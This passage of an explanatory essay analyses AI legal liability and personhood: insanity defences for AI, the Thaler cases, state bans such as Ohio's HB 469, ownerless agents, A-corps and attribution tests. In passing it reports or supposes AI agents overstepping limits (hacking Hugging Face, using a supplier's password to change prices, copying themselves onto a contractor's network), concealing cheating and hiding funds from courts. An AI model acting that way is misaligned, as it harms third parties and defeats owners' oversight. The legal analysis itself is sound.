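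The American rule can help AI companies, because it lets a jury in a civil case assign part of the fault to an insane person. In California each defendant pays only its own share of non-financial losses such as grief and lost companionship, which make up most of the claim when the victim is 83. If a jury valued those losses at $10 million and put 70% of the fault on Soelberg, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe $3 million between them. The victim's estate would have to seek the other $7 million from Soelberg's estate.

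### Hallevy's insane machine

Hallevy's model of direct liability would make an AI guilty of its own crimes. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, he asks whether a malfunctioning program could then claim something like insanity, and whether one infected by a virus could claim something like coercion or intoxication. He does not work out the details, but his argument suggests that they could, because if a guilty mind needs only the right kinds of information processing, a fault in that processing ought to be able to excuse the AI.

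The M'Naghten test is a good way to check this, taking its elements in turn.

English judges take "mind" in the phrase "disease of the mind" to mean the ordinary faculties of reason, memory and understanding, whether or not the disorder has a physical cause. A supporter of Hallevy could say that an AI agent has working versions of all three, and that corrupted files or malicious retraining can damage them. But few of the incidents that cause concern involve this kind of damage. The purchasing agent that cut the price of olive oil was working much as its training had shaped it to, as OpenAI's agents probably were when they attacked Hugging Face.

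In *R v Clarke* (1972), a depressed woman absent-mindedly put groceries in her own bag without paying. The Court of Appeal held that she had no "defect of reason", because she had not lost the power to reason and had merely failed to use it. On that approach, a chatbot that normally reasons well but invents a legal case has made a mistake and is not insane.

An AI agent could fail to know the nature and quality of its act. Developers often test agents in simulated environments, and an agent might delete a hospital's real records because it takes them for test data. A human employee who made that mistake would deny having a guilty mind, saying that she never meant to destroy real records, rather than plead insanity.

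**Knowledge that the act was wrong.** Any leading model will say, if asked, that breaking into another company's computers is illegal. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating, and concealment by a human defendant is among the best evidence against an insanity plea.

Hallevy's supporters could answer that knowing an act is wrong means more than being able to state the rule, and that a machine does not understand why the rule matters. But if present AI systems have no moral understanding, this answer would make them all insane all the time, and none could be guilty, which would contradict Hallevy's theory that AI systems can be guilty. He needs to use the same meaning of "know" for insanity as for guilt, where he says that processing information is enough for knowledge. By that standard, an agent that processes the fact that hacking is illegal knows that it is wrong, so the plea would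 rarely succeed.

Involuntary intoxication is a more promising comparison, because a hacked AI resembles someone whose drink has been spiked. The Model Penal Code excuses people in that position if they lacked substantial capacity to appreciate that their act was wrong or to control themselves. English law is stricter. In *R v Kingston* (1994), a man with paedophile tendencies claimed that a blackmailer had secretly drugged him before he abused a boy, but the House of Lords held that an intention formed under the influence of a drug is still an intention. So an English court that accepted Hallevy's theory might convict an AI whose safety training a criminal had removed, if the AI pursued its new aim deliberately.

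In practice, tampering matters because it can clear people of blame. In 2003 a British teenager, Aaron Caffrey, was tried for a computer attack that had disrupted the port of Houston in Texas. He said that intruders had taken control of his machine with a Trojan, a hidden malicious program, and the jury acquitted him. His defence did not depend on his computer's state of mind. If a criminal tampers with a company's AI agent, the company can make the same argument, and the criminal is the guilty person.

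The most direct objection to Hallevy is that a faulty machine is a defective product. When a lift drops or a car's brakes fail, nobody asks whether the machine is responsible, and calling the fault insanity adds nothing that an engineer or a court could use. The remedy would also be the same as for any defective product. A person found insane stays in hospital until it is safe to release them, and the equivalent for an AI is to take it out of service until it is repaired and tested. The plea would also help the victim to sue, because proof of the machine's "insanity" could also prove the kind of obvious malfunction from which an EU court must presume a defect.

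Hallevy reasonably replies that the two ideas can apply together. A patient who becomes psychotic because of a badly made medicine may have both an excuse for what he does and a claim against the manufacturer. But the patient needs the excuse because punishing him would be unjust, and a machine would need it only if punishment could be unjust to a machine. If that were ever true, a court would also have to decide what counts as a healthy AI, relying mainly on evidence from the system's developer.

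## What legal status AI systems have now

An AI system is not now a legal person, so no court can try it, and Hallevy's machine could not plead insanity. Legal personhood can be partial, though. It is a bundle of separate rights, duties and powers, and judges and legislators have often granted only some of them.

### A bundle that comes in parts

Liebman argues in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that the orthodox view, on which anything with legal rights or duties is a person, does not fit how the law treats animals and babies. If rights exist to protect interests, then anti-cruelty laws give animals rights, yet American judges keep ruling that animals are not persons. Newborn babies would have no rights if rights existed to protect choices, but lawyers count them as persons.

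Kurki avoids both results by treating personhood as a cluster of parts. Some parts protect the holder, such as the right to own things, the right not to be owned and the right to compensation for an injury. Others let the holder act or be held responsible for its acts, such as the power to make contracts and the capacity to be liable. No single part is necessary or sufficient for personhood.

Some people have had the burdens of legal personhood without its protections. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" who could be guilty of stealing mail, although she was also legally someone's property.

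| | Own property | Owe legal duties | Sue | Be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-old child | Yes | Hardly any | Yes, through an adult | Rarely with success |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ship (United States) | No | Yes, such as crew wages and collision damage | Only in its owner's name | Yes, up to its own value |
| Whanganui River (New Zealand) | Yes, including part of its bed | Yes | Yes, through its guardians | Yes, through its guardians |
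| AI system | No | No | No | No |

The ship is the closest of these to a machine. In American admiralty law a claimant can sue a ship by name, and a court can have it arrested and sold to pay the claim. In *The China* (1868), a steamship collided with a brig while in the charge of a pilot whom New York law had required it to take. The Supreme Court held the ship liable even though its owners had done nothing wrong. In England, the House of Lords decided in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1998) that the owners are the real defendants in such a suit, so the ship is closer to security for a debt.

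New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to settle Māori claims that went back to the nineteenth century. Two guardians act in the river's name, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in it and the other by the government. The river owns the parts of its bed that the government used to own, but not the water.

*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) cites the river and the company as evidence that lawmakers grant personhood for practical ends, whether or not the thing has a mind. That seems right, but every legal person in the table has people who can spend its money, instruct its lawyers or lose their investment. Legislators could give an AI system guardians too, though nobody has yet done so.

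### Stephen Thaler's machines

The main court cases on AI and legal status all involve the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler. He applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patents ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in ordinary legal usage means a human being, and elsewhere it refers to the inventor as "himself or herself". The judges said they only had to interpret the statute, not inquire into the rights of AI systems. Legal personhood would not have changed the result, because a company is a legal person and cannot be an inventor in the United States either.

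The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023). Under the Patents Act 1977 an inventor must be a natural person (a human being), and DABUS was not a person of any kind. Thaler also argued that he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The judges rejected this because that rule covers physical things, not ideas. They left open whether the law ought to protect inventions that a machine makes by itself. They also noted that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

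Thaler's copyright case came closer to deciding a question of personhood. He tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with another of his AI systems as its author. The appeal court in Washington ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). In American law a copyright belongs first to the author, and a machine cannot own property. The term of protection runs from the author's death, and the Copyright Act also refers to the author's heirs, nationality and signature, none of which a machine has.

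The machine's lack of legal status was part of the judges' reasoning, as evidence of what Congress meant by "author". Companies can be authors under the Act because a special provision treats an employer as the author of what its staff create. Thaler tried to use that provision, but the judges said it still requires a human creator. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

British copyright law gives the machine no legal status. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. South Africa granted a patent in 2021 that names the AI system DABUS as inventor, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention qualifies for a patent. The patent belongs to DABUS's creator, Stephen Thaler, and DABUS has no rights in it.

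### Electronic persons

The closest any major legislature has come to endorsing AI personhood was a European Parliament vote on 16 February 2017. By 396 votes to 123, members asked the European Commission to consider several ways to compensate people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was a long-term option to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots "the status of electronic persons" (quoted in Ehrett, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, 2026), which would make the robots themselves responsible for making good the damage they caused. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the aim was the pragmatic one of making someone liable for compensation even if no human was at fault, and nobody was proposing human-like rights.

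The resolution had no legal force. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea, partly because they thought it would let manufacturers escape responsibility. A group of experts advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that liability rules did not need legal personality for AI systems, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said there was no need for it.

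Baeyaert links the retreat from electronic personhood to the Commission's withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in 2025, but the EU had dropped that idea years earlier, and the directive never offered AI systems any legal status.

In July 2025, the Law Commission reopened the question of legal personality for AI in England and Wales. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* raises it as a possible but radical answer to responsibility gaps. The Commission doubted that present systems were advanced enough to justify it, but thought AI was developing fast enough to make the question worth discussing. The Commission made no proposal, and any proposal would have to specify which systems qualify, which rights and duties they get, and where the money to pay damages comes from.

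### American states that rule it out

Several American states have gone the other way and legislated against AI personhood before anyone has won it. Four have laws in force:

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Leaves AI, animals and similar things out of the definition of "person" in state statutes |
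| Utah | 2024 | Forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and a long list of other things |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Leaves AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines out of the definition of "person" in state statutes |

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes all four as bans. That is a little too strong for North Dakota and Tennessee, which only define a word. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly considered an outright ban, whose text would also have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies, but replaced it with the definition. A North Dakota judge could in principle still recognise an AI's personhood on a point that no statute covers, but would be unlikely to do so when legislators had just excluded it from the code.

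The AI Frontiers article, published on 1 September 2026, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a longer report on these bills, both count twelve states with laws or bills since 2022. Four have laws, and legislators have considered bills in the other eight, including Ohio, Oklahoma, Missouri, Wisconsin, South Carolina and Washington. Not all eight still have a live bill. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Oklahoma was not among the four states with laws in September. Twelve is a better figure than the "at least nine" that the Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* counted in June 2026. That article still listed Tennessee's bill as pending, although FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, shows that it became law in April.

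The early laws were aimed at the movement to give legal rights to animals and rivers, and had little to do with AI. In Liebman's account of the Idaho hearings, the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Washington State's bill came three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and it lists AI alongside weather and atmospheric gases. The Regulatory Review notes that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all had the same list of eleven categories, with definitions copied from Utah.

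Since 2025 the bills have been more directly about AI. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Oklahoma sponsor said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robots that companies have appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office. Existing law already addresses some of these concerns. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person.

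These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no legal status in those states anyway. AI Frontiers points out that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood through the common law, which courts develop case by case. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that litigates for animals, has challenged Utah's law for this reason, arguing that legislators have intruded on the courts' role. The case was still pending in June 2026. A state also cannot decide what a word means in a federal statute, so none of these laws would have affected Thaler's American cases.

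### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio bill goes further than any of the four laws. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it on 23 September 2025. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, sets out its provisions for legislators, and in outline they are:

- AI systems are "nonsentient" for all legal purposes. None can be a person or count as conscious or self-aware.
- An AI system cannot marry a human being or another AI system.
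- An AI system cannot be a director, officer or manager of a company, and any such appointment is void.
- An AI system cannot own or control property. Its assets belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.
- The owner or user answers for any harm that an AI system causes, even through misuse.
- An owner who fails to supervise a system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety may be negligent.
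- Developers and manufacturers are liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions causes the harm, but not for mere misuse by someone else.
- An AI system cannot bear liability, and any attempt to make it liable is void.
- Developers, manufacturers and owners must give priority to safety. The authorities must hear of any incident involving death, serious injury or major property damage. Labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself reduce anyone's liability.
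- A parent company can be liable if it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages, used a corporate structure to hide liability, or controlled the risky decisions while sheltering behind layers of companies.

Claggett told Ohio Capital Journal that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who testified for the bill, said it would close a loophole that could let a company disown its AI agent.

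The personhood clause in HB 469 would do very little to stop companies from shifting liability onto AI systems, because they already cannot do so. California's AB 316 bars that excuse in civil cases without mentioning personhood. HB 469's clause on harm, unlike its personhood clause, would change results.

In the olive oil case, the wholesaler owns the purchasing agent, and the employee is the user who directed it. Read literally, HB 469 could make either of them responsible for the supplier's $200,000 loss even if both had been careful, which would be harsh on the employee. A court might avoid that result by citing the supervision clause, which would be unnecessary if owners were already responsible for all harm. The harm clause would then only identify whom a victim can sue, and the victim would still have to prove fault. Legislators should specify which reading they intend.

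The property clause has a similar problem. It covers assets that an AI system merely manages, so on a literal reading a pensioner's savings would belong to the firm whose software invests them, a result nobody can have intended.

At the bill's hearings, TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, also objected that the definition of AI could cover almost any software and that the liability rules were "an existential risk" for developers. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who was broadly sympathetic to the bill, agreed about the definition and thought it would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation. Claggett promised to tighten it. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, worry that a patient with an AI-driven brain implant might lose the right to marry. That is far-fetched, because the bill denies personhood to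 the AI system, and the patient would still be a natural person.

The Ohio House of Representatives' page *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. The Ohio Legislature's page *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* shows that the bill was still in committee in late November 2026. It will lapse when the two-year legislative session ends at the end of 2026, unless both chambers pass it first.

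### Would a ban be premature?

*Ohio House Bill 469*, a blog post critical of the bill, describes a hypothetical AI system that runs on scattered computers, controls several million dollars in bitcoin, and has an anonymous or dead creator. The AI injures someone and offers to pay, but an Ohio court would have to dismiss the claim because no one can sue the AI and it cannot own the money.

The example is a problem for HB 469, but nearly as much of a problem for existing law, under which the victim cannot sue the AI either. As with the ship, American courts can already hear some cases against property itself. In 2020 the US government brought one against about 69,370 bitcoin linked to the Silk Road drugs market. Legislators could let victims bring similar claims without making the AI a person, although a court would still need some way to get control of the coins.

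A more general objection is that these laws settle the question too early. Tony Rost says in The Regulatory Review that they close it permanently, which is an overstatement because any later legislature can repeal them. But repeal takes effort, and few politicians would want to campaign for the rights of software. Rost suggests that Oklahoma could have given its bill a ten-year expiry date, so that the ban would apply now and legislators would have to vote again in the 2030s. Supporters would lose almost nothing by this. They might reply that companies planning for the long term need to know they can never shift blame to their AI, but liability rules can provide that assurance without deciding whether AI can be a legal person.

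### Three questions in one bill

HB 469 and Missouri's very similar AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, which the Missouri House of Representatives summarises in *HB 1769*, conflate the questions of whether an AI system is conscious, whether it may hold rights and whether it may bear liability.

Whether an AI system is conscious is a question of fact, and a vote cannot change the answer. Alexander and Simon compare AI systems with animals. The law does not treat a dog as a person or let anyone marry one, yet it does not declare that dogs have no feelings. Claggett's confidence that AI will never be sentient rests on the belief that only human beings bear the image of God. Researchers are much less sure. In a survey that Rost cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems would have some kind of inner experience within a decade. The figure deserves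 little weight because it reflects opinions on a question nobody knows how to test, but it is still hard to reconcile with a statute that rules out the possibility.

Consciousness alone does not settle which rights an entity has, since companies can own property without feeling anything and dogs cannot own property even though they feel pain. Consciousness would be a strong reason for some rights, such as protection from cruelty, but hardly any reason for others, such as the right to hold shares. AI Frontiers similarly distinguishes among a narrow status that exists to impose liability, protections for an AI's welfare, and political rights such as voting. It also argues that the newer bills confuse corporate personhood with human personhood.

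Something can be liable without having a mind or owning property, as the ship in *The China* was. Conversely, a four-year-old has a mind and owns things but almost never has to pay for harm they cause. HB 469's stated purpose concerns only who pays, and its clauses on harm, supervision and shell companies would work the same without its sentence on consciousness.

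## Whether legal personhood for AI is needed

American law can hold a ship liable although a ship has no mind, so having no mind does not automatically rule out liability for an AI system either. The main argument for making some AI systems legal persons builds on that, and its aim is compensation:

1. Some AI systems will cause harm for which no human being or company is responsible.
2. The victims should receive compensation anyway.
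3. Only a legal person can own money and answer a lawsuit.
4. Legislators should therefore make some AI systems legal persons.

The European Parliament's 2017 idea of electronic persons had the same aim. But the conclusion would help people only if the AI also had money, and the premises don't include a source for it.

### Harms with no responsible person

Often the people who built and ran an AI system are known, but the victim gets nothing because they were careful. This would happen in the olive oil wholesaler's case if the $5,000 safeguard really did cost more than the risk justified. Legislators who dislike that result can make the wholesaler or the developer strictly liable, as the CLAIM Act would do to developers, without giving the agent legal status.

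Shruti Rajagopalan, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, focuses on a harder case, AI agents whose developer and deployer are both unknown, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She compares these with agents that one firm builds and deploys, and with agents that have a separate but known developer and deployer. She applies five legal approaches to each group: agency law, product liability, negligence, strict liability, and enterprise liability, which makes a business bear the cost of the risks it creates. All five fail when the developer and deployer are unknown, because there is nobody to hold liable.

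The purchasing agent is not in that group, and neither were OpenAI's hacking agents. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, observes that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. This is a concession, since Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute and wants a new legal framework for AI. Lopez also accepts that nobody has yet documented an agent that has escaped its owner with its own money, although no technical barrier prevents this. The premise therefore applies mainly to cases that have not happened yet.

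### Should somebody pay the victim?

Legal systems often leave a loss with the victim, as they would if a power cut wiped out a supplier's price list. The argument for treating AI differently is that other people profit from a risk the victim never agreed to take.

Britain made a similar choice about cars. Drivers must have insurance, and when a driver is uninsured or flees the scene, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates the victim. The bureau does not have to find the driver, and the law does not have to treat the car as a legal person. Someone could therefore accept the second premise completely and still favour a compensation fund over legal personhood.

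### Must the AI own the money?

Only a legal person can own money, but the money that compensates a victim need not belong to whoever caused the harm. For example, when a debtor dies, creditors collect from the estate through an executor, although the estate is not a legal person in English law.

Ships are the closest precedent for AI personhood. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that maritime law lets a claimant proceed against a ship because ships move around, can do enormous damage and often have owners who can't be reached. They suggest the same for AI agents, so that a court could seize an agent's operating money or "arrest" its software.

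Leibo and colleagues would call that a form of legal personhood. Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard disagree in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* They cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which nobody thought the wine was at fault. Suing the casks let the court decide who was entitled to them when the owner was unknown or absent, and its ruling bound everyone with an interest in them. That account fits the wine case better than *The China*, in which the Supreme Court held a ship liable for a collision although its owners were blameless. On either account, a victim can sue and collect without anyone deciding that the thing is a person in general, so the third premise is too strong.

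Personhood by itself would give the victim very little. Rajagopalan writes that it would supply "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation" (the caption is the name at the top of the court papers). She traces two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and modern companies, and finds that they have always worked through human office-holders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. Blycha and colleagues note that a company's responsibility ultimately leads back to identifiable people.

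### An agent that nobody owns

Suppose an anonymous person builds the purchasing agent on a model that anyone can download, gives it some cryptocurrency and then dies. The agent keeps trading food, pays its own server bills and builds up $300,000. It then cuts the olive oil price as before, and the supplier loses $200,000.

An agent can cause this sort of trouble without being completely ownerless. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, divide decentralised AI into six layers: the model, its training, the computing power, the software around the model, the agent's identity and its ownership. They argue that partly decentralising several layers can together create a "governance vacuum", in which nobody is clearly in charge.

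**A claim against the agent's assets** would work like a claim against a ship. The court announces the seizure so that anyone with an interest can come forward. This helps to identify a hidden owner, who has to appear in court to get the $300,000 back. A court can reach money held at a cryptocurrency exchange, but coins are out of its reach if only the agent has the key, whereas a ship has to enter a port sooner or later.

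**Insurance or a compensation fund.** Compulsory insurance alone fails when an agent has no owner, since nobody is left to buy the policy, but a fund would still pay victims. In the earlier example, 10,000 businesses suffered ten $200,000 losses a year, which a levy of $200 each would cover. One ownerless incident a year would add only $20 to the levy. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also favours insurance or pooled funds where proving fault would be unrealistic. However, a fund does nothing to stop the agent, and careful firms pay as much as careless ones unless the levy varies with risk.

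**Registration.** Rajagopalan's scheme for AI agents would borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and road hauliers. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, proof of ability to pay, a traceable history and a power to suspend the agent. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register that draws on existing systems for numbering companies and securities. Some technical groundwork has begun. Lopez reports that on 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project that aims to do for AI agents roughly what domain names do for websites.

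An agent without an owner has nobody to register it. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* discusses putting the duty on the firms the agent has to deal with. Companies that rent out servers or move money, for example, would be liable for doing business with an agent that has no registration and no money set aside for claims. This seems the most promising way to deal with ownerless agents, because even an agent that can hide its wallet has to run on somebody's computer. It depends on those companies checking, including the ones in countries with little interest in the scheme.

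| Remedy | What the supplier would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against the agent's assets | Up to the full $200,000 | Useless if only the agent can open its wallet |
| Compulsory insurance | Nothing | Nobody is left to buy the policy |
| Compensation fund | The full loss, or a capped sum | Does not stop the agent |
| Registration | Nothing directly, but the agent is easier to cut off | Foreign firms may not check |
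| Legal personhood | A judgment against the agent | Useless if only the agent can open its wallet |

Personhood would have one advantage that the table leaves out. An agent that could lawfully hold an ordinary bank account would have less reason to keep its money where no court can find it. That might matter for agents willing to follow the rules, but an agent intent on avoiding them would not open the account.

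### The $1,000 company

If an AI system has an owner, giving the system legal personhood could leave the victim worse off. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that electronic persons would be hard to hold to account. They warned that past experiments with legal persons had produced some that were accountable but had no funds, and others that had funds but could not be held to account.

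The International Tin Council shows how this can happen. More than 20 governments set it up to steady the price of tin, and when it ran out of money in 1985 it owed banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The member governments could easily have paid, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the creditors could not recover from them because the council was a separate legal person.

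Suppose the law allows an AI agent to be a legal person, and the olive oil wholesaler gives its purchasing agent that status, with $1,000 in its account. If the agent changes the price list and the supplier wins its case against the agent, the supplier collects $1,000 of its $200,000 loss.

The wholesaler's incentives change as well. Going without the $5,000 safeguard was careless once the chance of a break-in passed 1 in 40. With the agent in a separate entity, the wholesaler could lose at most $1,000, so the safeguard would not be worth buying even if a break-in were certain.

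The supplier could still sue the wholesaler for negligence, because limited liability protects owners from their company's debts but not from claims over their own carelessness. American courts can also "pierce the veil" and make owners pay, but courts do so reluctantly, and only when the owners have abused the corporate form. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi operator had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. One of the cabs badly injured a pedestrian, who sued the operator personally. The state's highest court rejected the claim as the pedestrian had first put it, because thinly funding the companies was not enough by itself to make the operator liable.

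AI would make it much cheaper to divide a business into many entities so that each has little money to pay for the harm it causes. Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, describes the problem in a November 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). A taxi operator needs a cab for every company, whereas AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a business with $500,000 of assets runs its agents through one entity, and an agent causes a supplier to lose $200,000. The supplier can collect the full amount. If the business divides the same assets among 50 entities, the supplier can collect only $10,000 from the one that harmed it. A legal minimum of $10,000 in assets for each entity would not help, because each already holds that much.

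Zucca also worries that thousands of these entities may run on the same model. Ten unrelated losses a year come to $2 million. If the same defect hits all 10,000 businesses at once, losses reach $2 billion, equal to a thousand years of $200 levies. Rules on insurers' capital might not help much, because a common standard requires insurers to be able to survive 99.5% of years. A shared failure with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is rarer than that standard covers, so an insurer could meet the standard without allowing for such a failure, and the developer would get almost no reward for preventing one.

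Zucca argues that limited liability for AI entities could work if courts added together all the entities under common control and developers held capital to pay for defects in their models. Developers would have to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. That loss is $199,000 in the olive oil case, and a 5% share, which is what banks must keep when they sell bundles of loans, would cover $9,950 of it. But if the money comes from the businesses behind the AI, legislators could make those businesses directly liable, and separate personhood for the AI would do little for victims.

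### A company for AI agents to run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most developed recent case for AI entities. It proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own, as shareholders own a company. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

They start from the fact that AI agents are hard to count. In their opening example, a user lets an assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Three months later the FBI calls because something in the chain used a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents no longer exist. A register of A-corps would tie each action to a human owner. Every authorised action would carry a digital signature, and the AI in charge could give its helpers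 limited permissions, such as approving purchases up to $100.

Arbel and colleagues think that holding people liable is necessary but not enough. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can punish the worker as well as hold the shop liable, because the worker was best placed to prevent the attack. An AI agent may similarly know what it is about to do when no human does. It needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so the threat of losing them should affect its behaviour whether or not it is conscious. They also predict that the agents in an A-corp will share control only with agents whose goals they trust, and that badly organised A-corps will go bankrupt.

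This is a clever idea, but it depends on A-corps having enough assets to lose. By changing the price, the purchasing agent saves $40,000 on its own order. If its A-corp has only $1,000, a lawsuit cannot deter it. If the A-corp has $250,000, the prospect of paying the supplier's $200,000 would deter the agent, provided it thinks the chance of having to pay is above one in five. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to use the system. They would rely on veil-piercing and claims against careless owners, and accept that legislators might later have to remove the limit. Because people could create AI entities cheaply, it would be safer to begin with owners fully liable.

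The signature system also has a gap. An A-corp acts only through its digital certificate, so the order for 2,000 cases would clearly be its act. But the agent changed the price using the supplier's password, without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues plainly want A-corps to pay for wrongs like this, so the law would need another rule for attributing unsigned acts, and courts would again have to decide whose act the price change was.

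Something like an A-corp may already be possible. Gervais and Nay write that AI systems can lawfully operate limited liability companies in several US states without continuous human oversight. Brensing (2026) reports that a pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development. Pearson reports in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in mid-2026 letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied by asking what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up. His point about money is weaker for a company that must keep a large reserve.

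### Attribution without status

Gervais and Nay think courts can do most of what legal personhood is supposed to do without making AI a legal person. They separate three questions: whether an AI is a legal person (status), whose act its conduct counts as (attribution), and how to manage the risk and compensate victims (governance). Courts can decide attribution without settling status.

They also think courts can treat an AI's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. Their test has five factors:

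- how much the system chose for itself;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky or sensitive the setting was.

Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which agents' tools kept failing, and the agents never drifted from their goal. In experiments under severe constraints, some agents, without being told to, switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand. The results support treating such behaviour as purposeful, though they are of little help in deciding how a court should divide responsibility for it.

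In the olive oil case, the price change scores highly on initiative and probably on persistence. A court could treat it as intentional interference and attribute it to the wholesaler, a result close to the one Ayres and Balkin's presumption would produce. In a law-firm article, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) welcome the framework but point out that no recognised legal test yet includes the factors. A judge would also have to decide how many factors are enough.

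Gervais and Nay reject the objection that this is personhood under another name, because attribution applies to one legal question at a time. An agent's conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim without meeting the requirements of criminal law, and attribution would not let the agent own property or sue. Responsibility also stays with the people and companies behind the agent. Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument" and fear that it would help those people and companies escape blame.

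Their approach works well when a known person is behind the agent. They say that AI conduct, unlike an animal's, can always be traced to design choices by an identifiable person. An ownerless agent with an anonymous creator is a problem for this claim. The creator made design choices too, but a court cannot attribute conduct to someone it cannot identify.

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI is a mere tool, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). Under their analysis, a court would consider four things about a machine's behaviour: that people made the system (artifactuality), what it enables people to do (affordance), how far it acts towards goals (agentivity) and which person should answer for it (attribution). Depending on how transparent, supervised and predictable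 a system is, they would apply ordinary fault rules or strict liability, or have regulators prohibit it.

Nobody was watching the purchasing agent, and few people would have predicted its behavior, so it would probably fall under strict liability. The wholesaler or developer would then have to pay even though neither was careless. Allen and Gamper's scheme gives legislators a reason to apply strict liability to some agents and not others, which a single rule for all AI could not do.

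### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) starts with prevention and argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal instructions and would not break the law on its own initiative. A purchasing agent built this way would not have used the supplier's password after finding it.

Software owes no legal duties, which is also a problem for treating an AI agent like an employee. O'Keefe, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), would therefore make AI agents "legal actors", with real legal duties but no rights. Judging an agent's act as if a human had done it would be easier to introduce, because AI's legal status would not have to change. But this approach cannot work for a law written only for AI agents, such as a ban on erasing their own activity logs, which would have no human equivalent.

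Duties without rights are a little unusual but not incoherent. Legislators could also add rights later. O'Keefe counts this as an advantage, though opponents of AI personhood might see it as a danger.

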